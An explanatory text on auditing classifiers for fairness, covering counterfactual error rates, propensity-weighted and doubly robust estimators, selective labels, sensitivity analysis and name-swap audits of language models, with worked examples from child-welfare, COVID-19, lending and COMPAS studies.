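1. State the decision, the baseline and the outcome, including a time limit, such as the six months that Coston and colleagues allowed for a repeat call to the hotline.
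2. Collect each person's group, prediction, decision and outcome, along with the features that drove the decision. The developer must not have trained the classifier on the same records.
3. Estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with their features gets the treatment. The auditor can also estimate the probability that the person would have the outcome without it.
4. Use these estimates to calculate the untreated outcome rate among flagged people and among unflagged people in every group.
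5. Report the gaps between groups, with confidence intervals.

### Three assumptions

The estimates depend on three assumptions. One is consistency, which means that an untreated person's recorded outcome is their Y⁰, whatever treatment other people got. It fails if tutored students share their notes with untutored friends, because the friends' results no longer show what would happen if nobody had a tutor. Coston and colleagues consider consistency reasonable for the hotline, since investigating one family is unlikely to affect another. They also gave all the children in a family the same treatment value.

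Exchangeability means that, among people with the same recorded features, those who got the treatment would have done as well without it as those who went without:

Y⁰ ⊥ D | X

This assumption must hold within each group, so the features X should include the protected attribute. The assumption fails if a teacher assigns a tutor to a student because the student's parents are separating and the school's records don't mention the separation. No data can test it. Coston and colleagues defend it for the hotline by arguing that their data contain most of the information the call screeners use.

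Positivity means that everyone had some chance of going untreated. It doesn't hold if a school tutors every student who failed the previous exam, since the records then contain no untutored students like them. Coston and colleagues suggest removing cases in which treatment is nearly certain, because a decision-maker who already knows what to do doesn't need a risk score. The results then apply only to the people who remain.

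### Two estimators

Suppose a classifier flags 100 students in each of two groups, and half of the flagged students in each group have poor attendance. Without a tutor, 80% of the poor attenders and 40% of the good attenders would fail. This means 60% of the flagged students in each group would fail without a tutor, so the flag satisfies counterfactual predictive parity. In group 0, teachers tutor a random 20% of each kind of student. In group 1, they tutor 80% of the poor attenders and 20% of the good attenders. Every tutored student passes.

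| Flagged students | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untutored poor attenders | 40, of whom 32 fail | 10, of whom 8 fail |
| Untutored good attenders | 40, of whom 16 fail | 40, of whom 16 fail |
| Failure rate, everyone | 48% | 24% |
| Failure rate, untutored students only | 60% | 48% |
| Failure rate, weighted | 60% | 60% |

Observed outcomes show a gap of 24 points where none exists. Scoring only the untutored students, which is the usual way to evaluate a model that predicts Y⁰, still leaves a gap of 12 points. Most of group 1's poor attenders have tutors, so its untutored students are mainly those who were likely to pass anyway. Coston and colleagues warn of a similar problem in child welfare. Screeners more often investigate cases in which the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse, and the longer files in those cases may make risk easier to predict.

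The weighting estimator corrects for this by counting some untreated people more than once. For the n people in one group who have the same prediction, it is

rate = (1/n) × Σ (1 − D) × Y / (1 − π̂)

Σ sums over those n people, and π̂ is a person's estimated propensity score. The factor 1 − D removes treated people, whose records show only Y¹. Dividing by 1 − π̂, the estimated chance of going untreated, lets each untreated person also represent similar people who were treated. In group 1, a poor attender had a 20% chance of having no tutor, so each untutored one counts as five students, and their 8 failures count as 40. Each untutored good attender counts as 1.25 students, so their 16 failures count as 20. The total is 60 failures among 100 students.

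For flagged people, this rate is the counterfactual precision, the share who would have the outcome without treatment. Coston and colleagues estimate it with a second model, μ̂, which predicts the outcome without treatment from a person's features. An analyst can fit μ̂ to untreated people's records. Applied to one group, their estimator is

rate = (1/n) × Σ [ μ̂ + (1 − D) × (Y − μ̂) / (1 − π̂) ]

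The first term in the brackets is the model's estimate for each person, treated or not. The second term is the error in those estimates for untreated people, weighted as before.

This estimator is doubly robust, which means only one of the two models has to be right. Suppose the outcome model wrongly gives every student in group 1 a 50% chance of failing. The first term is then 50 failures. Untutored poor attenders had 8 failures rather than the predicted 5, and weighting turns the 3 extra failures into 15. Untutored good attenders had 16 rather than the predicted 20, and weighting turns the shortfall of 4 into 5. Adding 15 to the first term and subtracting 5 gives 60 again. If the outcome model is right but the propensity model wrongly gives everyone a 50% chance of a tutor, the weighting estimator falls to 48% and the doubly robust one stays at 60%. If both models are wrong in these ways,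 both estimators give 48%.

Adding an outcome model to the propensity model doesn't correct for a reason for treatment that the records omit, because both models use the same features. Wastvedt and colleagues prefer weighting for clinical audits because doctors often choose treatments using well-known combinations of facts, whereas the biology behind an outcome is hard to model. If the outcome model is wrong, the doubly robust estimator relies on the propensity model anyway. Wastvedt and colleagues also divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%.

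Coston and colleagues calculate the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval by dividing the variance of the bracketed terms by n, taking the square root, and multiplying by 1.96. In the school example, with both models right, the estimate is 60% for both groups, plus or minus 11 points for group 0 and 15 points for group 1. The interval is wider for group 1 because ten untutored students with poor attendance have to represent fifty. The estimated gap between the groups is zero, plus or minus 18 points. With only 100 flagged students in each group, this audit couldn't rule out a serious disparity.

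### Simulated cases

Coston and colleagues compared three ways of evaluating a model: using everyone's observed outcomes, using only untreated people's outcomes, and using the doubly robust estimator. They began with 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew both potential outcomes. The two groups have the same untreated risk, and treatment cuts that risk by 90% for everyone, but 71% of group 1 is treated, compared with 40% of group 0. As a result, 17% of people have the outcome in the observed data, whereas 40% would have it without treatment.

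An ordinary model was trained on everyone's observed outcomes, and a counterfactual model was trained on untreated people to predict Y⁰, the outcome without treatment. The counterfactual model predicted the true Y⁰ better, but the ordinary model scored better when both were evaluated against observed outcomes. Evaluating the models only on untreated people also gave inaccurate results, and the doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth. Adding the treatment decision as an input to the ordinary model didn't solve its problems. When treatment only halved the risk, the two models performed much more similarly, though the counterfactual model's scores still matched the true risks better.

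The simulation favored the doubly robust estimator because no unmeasured factors influenced treatment and both of the estimator's models had the same mathematical form as the equations that generated the data.

Coston and colleagues then used the simulation to test a method that adjusts scores until the groups have equal observed error rates. These rates are averages of scores rather than counts of flags. The false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among people with the outcome, and the false positive rate is the average score among people without it.

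| | Group 0, before | Group 1, before | Group 0, after | Group 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, observed outcomes | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| False negative rate, untreated outcomes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| False positive rate, observed outcomes | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| False positive rate, untreated outcomes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The original scores showed no gap between the groups on the counterfactual measure. The adjustment removed a gap of 0.02 in the observed false negative rates but created a gap of 0.06 in the counterfactual ones. It also made the scores worse at identifying people in need in both groups, especially in group 0, whose members were already less likely to get treatment. When treatment cut the risk by 70% instead of 90%, the new gap was only 0.01, so the harm from the adjustment depends heavily on how well treatment works.

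Another correction reweights the training data so that the observed outcome is equally common in each group. In simulation, this made the untreated base rates unequal when they had been equal. Coston and colleagues didn't try either correction on the hotline data, where base rates and error rates were already balanced by race, so their evidence that such corrections can backfire comes entirely from simulation.

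### Calls to the hotline

The Allegheny County data contain over 1,000 features for each call, including the screener's ratings of risk and danger. Coston and colleagues again trained an ordinary and a counterfactual model, this time using random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The ordinary model performed better when evaluated on observed outcomes, the two models performed equally well on the calls that nobody investigated, and the counterfactual model performed better in the doubly robust evaluation.

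They also checked calibration by race. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people who score 30% have the outcome. A score that is calibrated for the untreated outcome in every group satisfies counterfactual predictive parity, because people with the same score have the same rate of the untreated outcome regardless of race.

The counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated by race when measured against observed outcomes. Black families were more likely to be investigated, and investigations reduced repeat calls, so the model appeared to overestimate their risk. In the doubly robust evaluation, the same model was well calibrated for both black and white families, while the ordinary model underestimated the risk for both. An auditor who relied on observed outcomes would have rejected the better model as unfair.

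Nobody knows the true Y⁰ of a family that the county investigated, so Coston and colleagues looked for other evidence. Social workers decide first whether to investigate, then whether to offer services, and then whether to place a child outside the home. If they judge risk well, average risk should rise at each stage. The counterfactual model's scores followed this pattern. The ordinary model gave high-risk ratings to more of the calls that screeners had turned away than of the calls in any other category.

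At the time, screeners investigated about half of all calls. If they had investigated the half that the counterfactual model scored highest, they would have investigated 73% of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home. Using the ordinary model's scores, they would have investigated only slightly more than half of those cases, which is little better than choosing calls at random.

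Coston and colleagues also measured how well each model ranked cases, using the probability that a case with the later decision scores higher than one without it (0.50 for random guessing).

| Later decision | Ordinary model | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| Placement outside the home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Offer of services | 0.40 | 0.63 |

These checks support the doubly robust evaluation, but they measure agreement with social workers. If the workers overestimate the risk in black families, a model could match their judgments by making the same error. The calibration results have a related weakness because they depend on the records containing every important reason for an investigation.

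### The COVID-19 audit

Wastvedt and colleagues audited a model that a large health system in the American Midwest used to help decide which patients to transfer to special COVID-19 hospitals. The developers had trained it on 1,469 patients. The audit covered 3,519 others who tested positive between October 2020 and December 2021. The treatment was transfer, and the outcome was death or readmission within 30 days. Wastvedt and colleagues flagged patients with a score above 0.15, about a fifth of the total, and compared six groups defined by age (under 55, or 55 and over) and race (white, black or other).

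They estimated the propensity score from patients' other illnesses, medicines, emergency visits, laboratory results and vital signs. They tried a random forest and a simpler regression, and chose the regression because its weights made the untransferred patients more similar to the whole population. They also removed 19 patients whose chance of transfer was above 70%, since those patients would probably have been transferred whatever their score.

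The audit found large differences in counterfactual error rates, and the u-values for the average and the largest gap were high at a tolerance of 0.1. Most of the unfairness was between older and younger patients, although error rates also differed by race within each age group. The developers had built the model to predict intensive care, ventilation or death, so some of its apparent errors may have arisen because the audit used a different outcome.

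Some groups were too small to give useful results. The estimates for younger patients of other races had very wide intervals. For younger black patients, Wastvedt and colleagues couldn't calculate an interval for the false negative rate. They calculate intervals by redrawing patients from the data many times and measuring how much the estimate varies, but this group had too few relevant patients for the redrawn samples to differ.

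The audit measured error rates, so a doctor can't use it to judge whether a flag meant the same risk in every group. Auditors could check this with the same records and weights, but only by using flagged patients who stayed where they were, which would leave even fewer people in the small groups.

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, addressed the problem by estimating a group's error rate as the overall error rate multiplied by a ratio. Bayes' rule gives a version for precision:

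precision in group a = overall precision × P(A = a | Y⁰ = 1, Ŷ = 1) / P(A = a | Ŷ = 1)

If 60% of all flagged patients would have the outcome without treatment, and a group makes up 5% of flagged patients but 4% of the flagged patients who would have the outcome, its precision is 60% × 4/5 = 48%. For error rates, Wastvedt and colleagues estimate the corresponding ratio with models fitted to patients from every group. In simulations with 200 patients, the older weighting method sometimes failed to produce an estimate in every one of the four groups, while the new method always produced one, even with 100 patients. An auditor can also estimate group membership from hospital records that contain no predictions or outcomes, although this helped only when membership was hard to predict from the main data.

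This method requires the extra assumption that people with the same features have the same untreated risk, whatever their group. The estimates in the simulations were robust to violations of this assumption. Even so, auditors checking for predictive parity should be cautious about relying on it, because an unrecorded hardship that raises one group's risk could make the same flag indicate different levels of risk in different groups.

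### Selective labels

A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, whereas a school eventually sees an exam result for every student. The bank's data have selective labels, because the auditor needs the outcome under approval for every applicant but has it only for those who were approved.

Both estimators still work if the auditor swaps the roles of the two decisions and weights approved applicants to represent similar applicants the bank refused. Neither estimator used the tutored students' exam results, so the missing information is much the same in both settings. However, positivity is often a bigger problem in lending, because a bank may refuse everyone below a certain credit score.

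*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves for three fairness measures that equality among accepted people doesn't guarantee equality in the whole population. One of these measures is equality of opportunity, which for a bank means accepting the same share of creditworthy applicants from every group. Among the applicants the bank accepted, that share is always 100%, so checking only them can't reveal a difference between groups.

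Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions can also mislead. For a gap between groups in the share of people able to repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₀ × e₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the bank refuses, and e is the model's average error for those people. Suppose the model overestimates refused applicants' chance of repaying by 10 percentage points on average in both groups. If the bank refuses 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, the errors add 5 points to group 1's rate and 2 points to group 0's. The auditor finds a gap of 3 points even if the true gap is zero.

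The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) argues that developers may misjudge whether a system meets this requirement if they count only observed outcomes. When the recorded features account for which outcomes are missing, the paper's method estimates the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Without that assumption, the method can sometimes still identify an alternative system that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The result without the assumption covers demographic parity but not predictive parity.

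### Unrecorded reasons for treatment

If teachers know things about students that the records don't show, the auditor can ask how strong the effect of this hidden information would have to be to change the audit's conclusion. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives a method that covers precision as well as error rates.

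In one version, the auditor chooses a number Γ (gamma) and assumes that tutored students would have failed without a tutor at between 1/Γ and Γ times the rate of untutored students with the same features. Exchangeability corresponds to Γ = 1. Suppose the flagged students within each group have identical records:

| Flagged students | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share tutored | 25% | 5% |
| Failure rate of untutored students | 40% | 50% |
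| Untreated rate if Γ = 1 | 40% | 50% |
| Untreated rate if Γ = 1.5 | 36.7% to 45% | 49.2% to 51.3% |

With Γ = 1.5, the tutored students in group 0 would have failed at a rate between 26.7% and 60%. They make up a quarter of the group's flagged students, so the rate for all flagged students in the group lies between 36.7% and 45%. The ranges for the two groups don't overlap, so hidden reasons of this strength can't explain the whole gap. The ranges meet when Γ reaches about 1.9, the breakdown value. An auditor can report that number and let readers judge whether teachers could know that much more than the records show.

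Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third of the applications led to a loan, partly because some applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps after finding a better one elsewhere. Among applications that led to loans, a credit score's average squared error was 24% larger for people with below-median incomes than for those with higher incomes. This difference could be explained away only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same features. But the score ranked applicants by risk about equally well in the two income groups, so whether the audit finds a disparity depends on the measure. Rambachan and colleagues didn't report a gap in precision.

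Random assignment can narrow the range without any guess about Γ. Suppose a hotline assigns calls to screeners at random, and one screener investigates 10% of the flagged calls she receives. If 45% of all her flagged calls go without an investigation and lead to a second call, the untreated rate is at least 45%. It is at most 55%, which would require every investigated family to have been the subject of another call if left alone. These bounds hold regardless of why the screener chose those 10%.

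Another approach uses records from before a treatment existed. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) used such records to study who received Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, rather than to audit a classifier. They compared racial groups by the share of patients who got the drug among those who would have died without it. The earlier records show how likely patients with given features were to die without the drug, provided that this risk stayed the same after the drug arrived.

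Knowing how many patients would die without a drug can be enough to narrow down how many of them received it. If 90 of 100 patients would die without the drug and doctors treat 50, at least 40 of the 90 must have received it, because at most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway. Deaths were too rare in the Paxlovid data for this reasoning to help, so Byun and colleagues also had to limit how strongly unrecorded reasons could affect who was treated. They assumed that, among patients with the same record, those who would die without the drug and those who would survive had chances of treatment that differed by at most a certain ratio.

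Black patients who would have died without Paxlovid were less likely to get it than white patients in the same position, as long as hidden factors changed a patient's chance of treatment by a ratio of no more than 1.11. The comparison with Asian patients held up to 1.21. Byun and colleagues calculated that diabetes, a known risk factor, changed the chance of treatment by a ratio of at most 1.09. The result for black and white patients would therefore hold, narrowly, if a hidden factor were as strong as diabetes. But how ill a patient looks to the doctor might easily have a stronger effect.

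An auditor could use early records more directly by running the classifier on people from the period before treatment. Every outcome from that period is a Y⁰, so the auditor could compare untreated outcome rates between groups without assuming exchangeability. The comparison would be of little use for current patients if a vaccine or a new variant had since changed their risk.

### Auditing a tool already in use

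Once a school starts using a classifier, its flags influence who gets a tutor, which changes the outcomes later used to audit it. Suppose that 70% of flagged students would fail without a tutor and that tutoring always works. If teachers tutor a random 10% of flagged students, 63% of flagged students fail. If teachers come to trust the tool and tutor 90%, also chosen at random, only 7% fail. An audit of observed outcomes would suggest that the flags had become almost worthless, although they identify need as well as before. If teachers follow the tool more closely for one group than for the other, a gap in observed predictive value also appears.

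The estimators can correct for this only if some flagged students go without a tutor. When teachers tutor 95% of them, each untutored student has to represent about 20 flagged students. Teachers overrode the tool for these untutored students, often because they knew something that wasn't in the records, so exchangeability is least plausible where the audit relies on the fewest people. If teachers tutor all of the flagged students, the records contain no information about how those students would do without a tutor.

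The propensity model should also account for the tool's output. Wastvedt and colleagues define the propensity score as the chance of treatment given a person's group, features and yes-or-no flag. If teachers can see the score behind the flag, the model needs that score as well, because they may give more help to a student who scores 95 than to one who scores 61.

Records from older versions of the tool can also help. In the lending case, Valdrighi and colleagues pool the records of everyone accepted under any earlier policy. Suppose three versions would accept a certain kind of applicant with probabilities of 0%, 20% and 30%. The chance that at least one accepts such a person is 1 − (1 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 44%, so the pooled data contain outcomes for people the current version always refuses. Pooling assumes that applicants with the same features are as likely to repay now as they were under the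 earlier versions. The features may change, since a refusal can affect an applicant's file the next time they apply.

The most reliable data come from making random exceptions to the tool's advice. A bank can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and a school with too few tutors can use a lottery to decide which flagged students get tutoring. The hotline has less freedom, because screeners must act on any apparent danger to a child. It could randomise only the borderline calls, so the untreated rate among the most serious cases would remain unknown.

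## How is a classifier audited for the effect of a protected attribute?

An audit for the effect of a protected attribute compares predictions with other predictions, so testing a finished classifier doesn't require the later outcome Y. The auditor can run the test before anyone acts on a flag, and past treatment can't distort the test the way it distorts observed outcomes. It is hard to decide what else about a person would be different if their race or sex were different, and auditors deal with this in three ways.

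| Procedure | What the auditor needs | What a changed prediction establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Input change: edit the attribute, or a stand-in such as a name, and query the classifier again | Access to the classifier, and an input that states or signals the attribute | The classifier responds to that input |
| Matching: compare real people from different groups who are alike on chosen features | Records from both groups and a list of features to match on | People who are alike on those features get different predictions |
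| Causal model: recompute every feature the attribute affects, then query again | Access to the classifier, and equations justified by data or outside knowledge | The attribute affects the prediction, if the equations are right |

Only the causal model tests the criterion of Kusner and colleagues, but people use the name "counterfactual fairness" for all three. The *Fairness* page of Google's machine-learning course uses it for matching, where two college applicants who are identical except for their group should get the same prediction. In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) use it for input change. They call a classifier counterfactually fair if f(x, a) = f(x, a′), where f is the prediction for features x and attribute a, and they acknowledge that this omits the causal part of the original definition. The insurer that priced by car colour alone would pass both tests.

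### One taxpayer and three audits

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. A tax authority predicts fraud from income, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and

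income = 0.5 + 0.2N + U

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his background factor U is 0.2. As an immigrant, he would have an income of 0.7. If the authority flags everyone whose income is below 0.8, Bob is not flagged.

An auditor who changes only the nationality in Bob's file finds no effect, because the classifier doesn't use nationality. An auditor who compares Bob with an immigrant whose income is also 0.9 finds no effect either. But an auditor who also recomputes Bob's income as if he were an immigrant finds that the classifier would have flagged him. The same is true of every local with an income between 0.8 and 1.

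Suppose the authority also flags anyone who lives in a certain district, where most residents are immigrants. Changing Bob's nationality in the file still has no effect, but the immigrant with the same income may well live in that district and be flagged. Matching on income can therefore detect a difference that arises from where people live, although it can't establish that nationality is the reason the person lives there. If the auditor also matches on district, the difference disappears again.

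### Changing names for a language model

Language models can act as classifiers when asked a yes-or-no question about an applicant. Because they read names, auditors usually test them by changing the applicant's name and checking whether the answer changes.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, added 40 names chosen to signal race and sex to each of 36 nameless profiles, 12 each for hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked them in sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, too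 small to distinguish from zero.

Finding no gap means little if the audit couldn't have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested what their audit could detect by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They recovered a large one almost in full (0.48 of 0.50), but couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. After collecting more hiring rankings, they ruled out a penalty for black names of more than about a twentieth of a position in hiring, but they couldn't rule out a penalty of similar size in lending or triage.

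The format of the question also affects an audit's results. When the four profiles in a set were identical except for the names, the models ranked them as tied every time. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't reveal how the models treat race. The models also identified most of these requests as fairness tests. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on sets in which the profiles differed in quality, which made the comparison of names harder to notice. In those sets, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race.

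Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with black names. Of the 13 later models, nine advanced applicants with black names more often, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap.

An average gap can hide many individual changes. GPT-3.5 gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the black name in 443. The 2.12-point gap reflects only the difference of 510 pairs. A test of individual decisions would count all 1,396 if the name caused each change.

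A language model may change its answer even when the auditor changes nothing in the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites tests of six clinical models in which repeating the same prompt changed the model's action between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time. An auditor has to measure this rate first, because a name swap that changes answers no more often than repeating the prompt is not evidence of bias.

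Young and Matthews asked 17 models to assess pain and decide on opioids for patients whose race and sex the prompt either stated or signalled with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main set was significant after correction, and they could rule out differences of more than one point in pain ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioid decisions were less conclusive, and differences of around 20 percentage points remained possible in a smaller study of four models.

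Another problem is deciding what to change. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, once in the role of a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten cases, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But besides having different names, titles and pronouns, the female versions used words such as "empathetic" where the male ones used words such as "decisive".

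Keita and colleagues tested the two kinds of change separately on 300 résumés with four of the models. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. The male-coded wording raised it in all four models in both roles. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

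Whether the rest counts as an effect of sex depends on why the wording differs. If women describe the same work differently because of how others treat women, counterfactual fairness counts that difference as an effect of sex. An auditor would then need evidence of how real résumés differ, but Keita and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical words.

### Resetting a list of proxies

When a classifier uses a table of features instead of text, an auditor can change several inputs at once. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) divides the inputs into merit features and protected proxies, resets the proxies to the values of the favoured group, and scores each person again. The proxies were sex, race and being 40 or older. The audit covered a model that Barach trained on US census data to predict incomes above $50,000, not real hiring software.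 Barach treated a positive prediction as a decision to advance a job applicant.

The reset changed 8.0% of the decisions. Only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances, so the other changes turned acceptances into rejections. This is odd, because the reset was meant to give everyone the favoured group's values. A likely reason is that Barach treated people over 40 as disadvantaged, although older people tend to earn more in these data.

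The model advanced women at only 8% of the rate for men. When Barach replaced every changed decision with its counterfactual version, the figure rose to 45%, still far below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to merit features correlated with sex, such as education and working hours. The reset does not change these features, just as changing Bob's nationality did not change his income. Barach therefore describes the method as measuring how much a scoring system relies on the listed proxies, not what causes what in the world.

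The result also depends on listing the right proxies. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested this in *KAISEN* on artificial patient records, where they knew the cause of every disparity. In 48 runs covering 16 diseases, they inflated certain features for disadvantaged patients, so the model relied on misleading information about them. Their audit replaces the listed proxies with another group's values and measures how far the predictions move. A second check, which requires Y, compares predictions with recorded outcomes to see whether poor record-keeping caused the disparity.

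The audit identified the model as the source of the disparity in all 48 runs with the right list of features, but in none with a list of unrelated features. With the unrelated features, it reported "no material disparity" in 36 runs and poor record-keeping in the other 12, and nothing in the output indicated a mistake. Roy and colleagues conclude that auditors should choose and justify the list before the audit and publish it with the result.

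### Matching applicants for credit

Popoola and Sheppard (2025) object in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* that changing the input can describe people who hardly exist, like the white suspect in Leavitt's Brownsville example. They instead pair each applicant with the real applicant from the other group who is most similar in financial features such as income and debt.

Popoola and Sheppard also require both applicants to have the same recorded outcome, so unlike most matching, theirs needs Y. This is a drawback in lending because repayment is observed only for applicants who received loans (the selective labels problem). They call the matched applicants proxies and "do not claim causal counterfactual validity".

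Popoola and Sheppard compare the predictions for each applicant and their match, as well as the reasons for those predictions. They calculate how much each feature moves a person's score away from that of an average applicant, then compare the two patterns on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). On a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, with gender as the attribute, an ordinary neural network gave 68% of people the same prediction as their match but a clearly different pattern. That share was about 90% with three standard methods for reducing unfairness, and 17% with a network they trained to keep the patterns similar.

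These figures don't establish that the networks judged men and women by different rules. Suppose a model adds income and savings, whatever the applicant's sex. A woman has slightly above-average income and average savings, and the man matched with her has average income and slightly above-average savings. Her score differs from the average only because of income, and his only because of savings. The difference between their patterns is 0.71, although the applicants are almost identical and the model treats them the same way. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people can affect the measure, but argue that close matching limits the problem. Close matching doesn't help in this case, because the measure compares the proportions between features and ignores how small the amounts are.

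### Working with an uncertain causal model

A causal model avoids these problems only if the auditor knows which features the attribute affects. Ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs. An algorithm can discard the graphs that don't fit the correlations in the data, but several usually remain. For example, a correlation between nationality and income fits an arrow in either direction, and the auditor needs outside knowledge to rule out that income determines nationality.

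Valério and colleagues deal with this by repeating the audit for many graphs. They used the COMPAS records of 6,150 black and white defendants to train three classifiers that predict reoffending without using race, so changing race in the input would not change their predictions. They then drew 100 random samples from the training records and ran a graph-finding algorithm on each. The only assumptions they gave the algorithm were that race, sex and age don't affect each other and that all three come before criminal history and the current charge.

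This produced 352 graphs. For each one, Valério and colleagues fitted equations, used the three steps of Kusner and colleagues' method to recompute every test defendant's features under the other race, and queried the classifiers again.

| Classifier | White defendants' low-risk predictions that became high-risk | Black defendants' high-risk predictions that became low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42% | 37% |
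| Gradient-boosted trees | 29% | 28% |
| Logistic regression | 27% | 39% |

The results varied little between graphs. For logistic regression, the 27% figure ranged from 25% to 29%. But this range covers only uncertainty about the arrows between recorded features, because Valério and colleagues assume that the equations are linear and that no hidden variable influences more than one feature.

A mistaken rule about the graph can also produce a narrow range. In a simulation, Valério and colleagues first specified only that the attribute comes before the other features, and 60% of one classifier's negative predictions switched. When they also ruled out an arrow from the attribute to one feature, the figure fell to 0.3%, with a range of 0% to 5%. An auditor who ruled out that arrow by mistake would be confident that the classifier was fair.

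### Why more data may not settle the question

Counterfactual fairness compares the same person in two groups, but records show each person in only one. In the invented school described earlier, 60% of students in group a and 20% in group b lack resources at home, and classifier 1 flags all of these students. Suppose the auditor doesn't have the equation that determines who would lack resources in each group, but knows that nothing influences both a student's group and their resources.

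With unlimited records, the auditor could establish the 60% and the 20% exactly, but not how many students would lack resources in both groups. If everyone who would lack them in group b would also lack them in group a, then 40% of students would have a different flag in the other group. If nobody would lack them in both, the share is 60% + 20% = 80%. Both possibilities fit the records, so statisticians say that this share is not identifiable.

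Partial identification means reporting the whole range of answers that fit the data, here 40% to 80%. Since at least 40% of students would have a different flag, the classifier fails counterfactual fairness under every equation that fits the data. If 30% of each group lacked resources, however, the range would be 0% to 60%, and no amount of data of this kind could establish whether the classifier was fair. The data do determine the average effect on flags, which is 40 points in the first case and zero in the second.

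### Hidden common causes

The 40% to 80% range depends on the assumption that group and resources have no common cause. If events before the students were born instead made families in group a poorer, students in group b no longer show what would have happened to group a's students had they been in group b.

Let r be the share of group a's students who would lack resources if they were in group b. Without a common cause, r would be 20%, the share among students actually in group b, but a common cause could give r any value. Since 60% of group a's students lack resources now, at least 60% − r of the group would lose their flag if they were in group b.

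| r | Flagged students in group a who would lose the flag in group b |
|---|---|
| 20% | At least 67% |
| 40% | At least 33% |
| 60% | Possibly none |

A hidden cause could therefore explain the whole difference only if r were at least 60%, three times group b's rate. An auditor can report that threshold just as they would report the breakdown value for unrecorded reasons for treatment. A hidden cause can also hide an effect. If families in group a were otherwise better off than those in group b, r would be below 20%, and group membership would matter more than it appears to from the records.

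*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* audits Northpointe's own COMPAS scores, allowing for hidden common causes and assuming no particular form for the causal model's equations. When every recorded variable has only a few values, a limited number of background types can represent any causal model that fits a given graph. The analysis of race needed only 17. The method repeatedly draws models that match the records, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The records can't distinguish between models that fit them equally well, so this range isn't a strict bound and depends partly on the method's starting assumptions about how likely each model is.

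The ranges for sex were wide. A woman with a misdemeanour charge and at most two prior offences would have been 8 to 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score if she had been a man. A woman with a felony charge and more than two priors would have been 2 to 41 points less likely. For the other two combinations of charge and priors, the range included zero.

For race, the paper concludes that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness. This follows directly from the causal graph, which has no path from race to the score and links the two only through hidden common causes. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score, and without a causal path, this whole gap had to count as spurious. The spurious effect was estimated at 23 to 28 points. The paper still considers the gap unfair because the algorithm may be inferring something like a defendant's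 postcode and using it against black defendants.

Three analyses of the Broward County records reach different conclusions about how race affects predictions. Valério and colleagues, who assumed there were no hidden common causes, found that changing a person's race would change many predictions. Plečko and Bareinboim found both direct and indirect effects in Northpointe's predictions. The partial identification paper found no effect. The results may differ partly because Valério and colleagues trained their own classifiers and because the papers define the groups differently. But the analyses also make different assumptions about why race and criminal history are linked.

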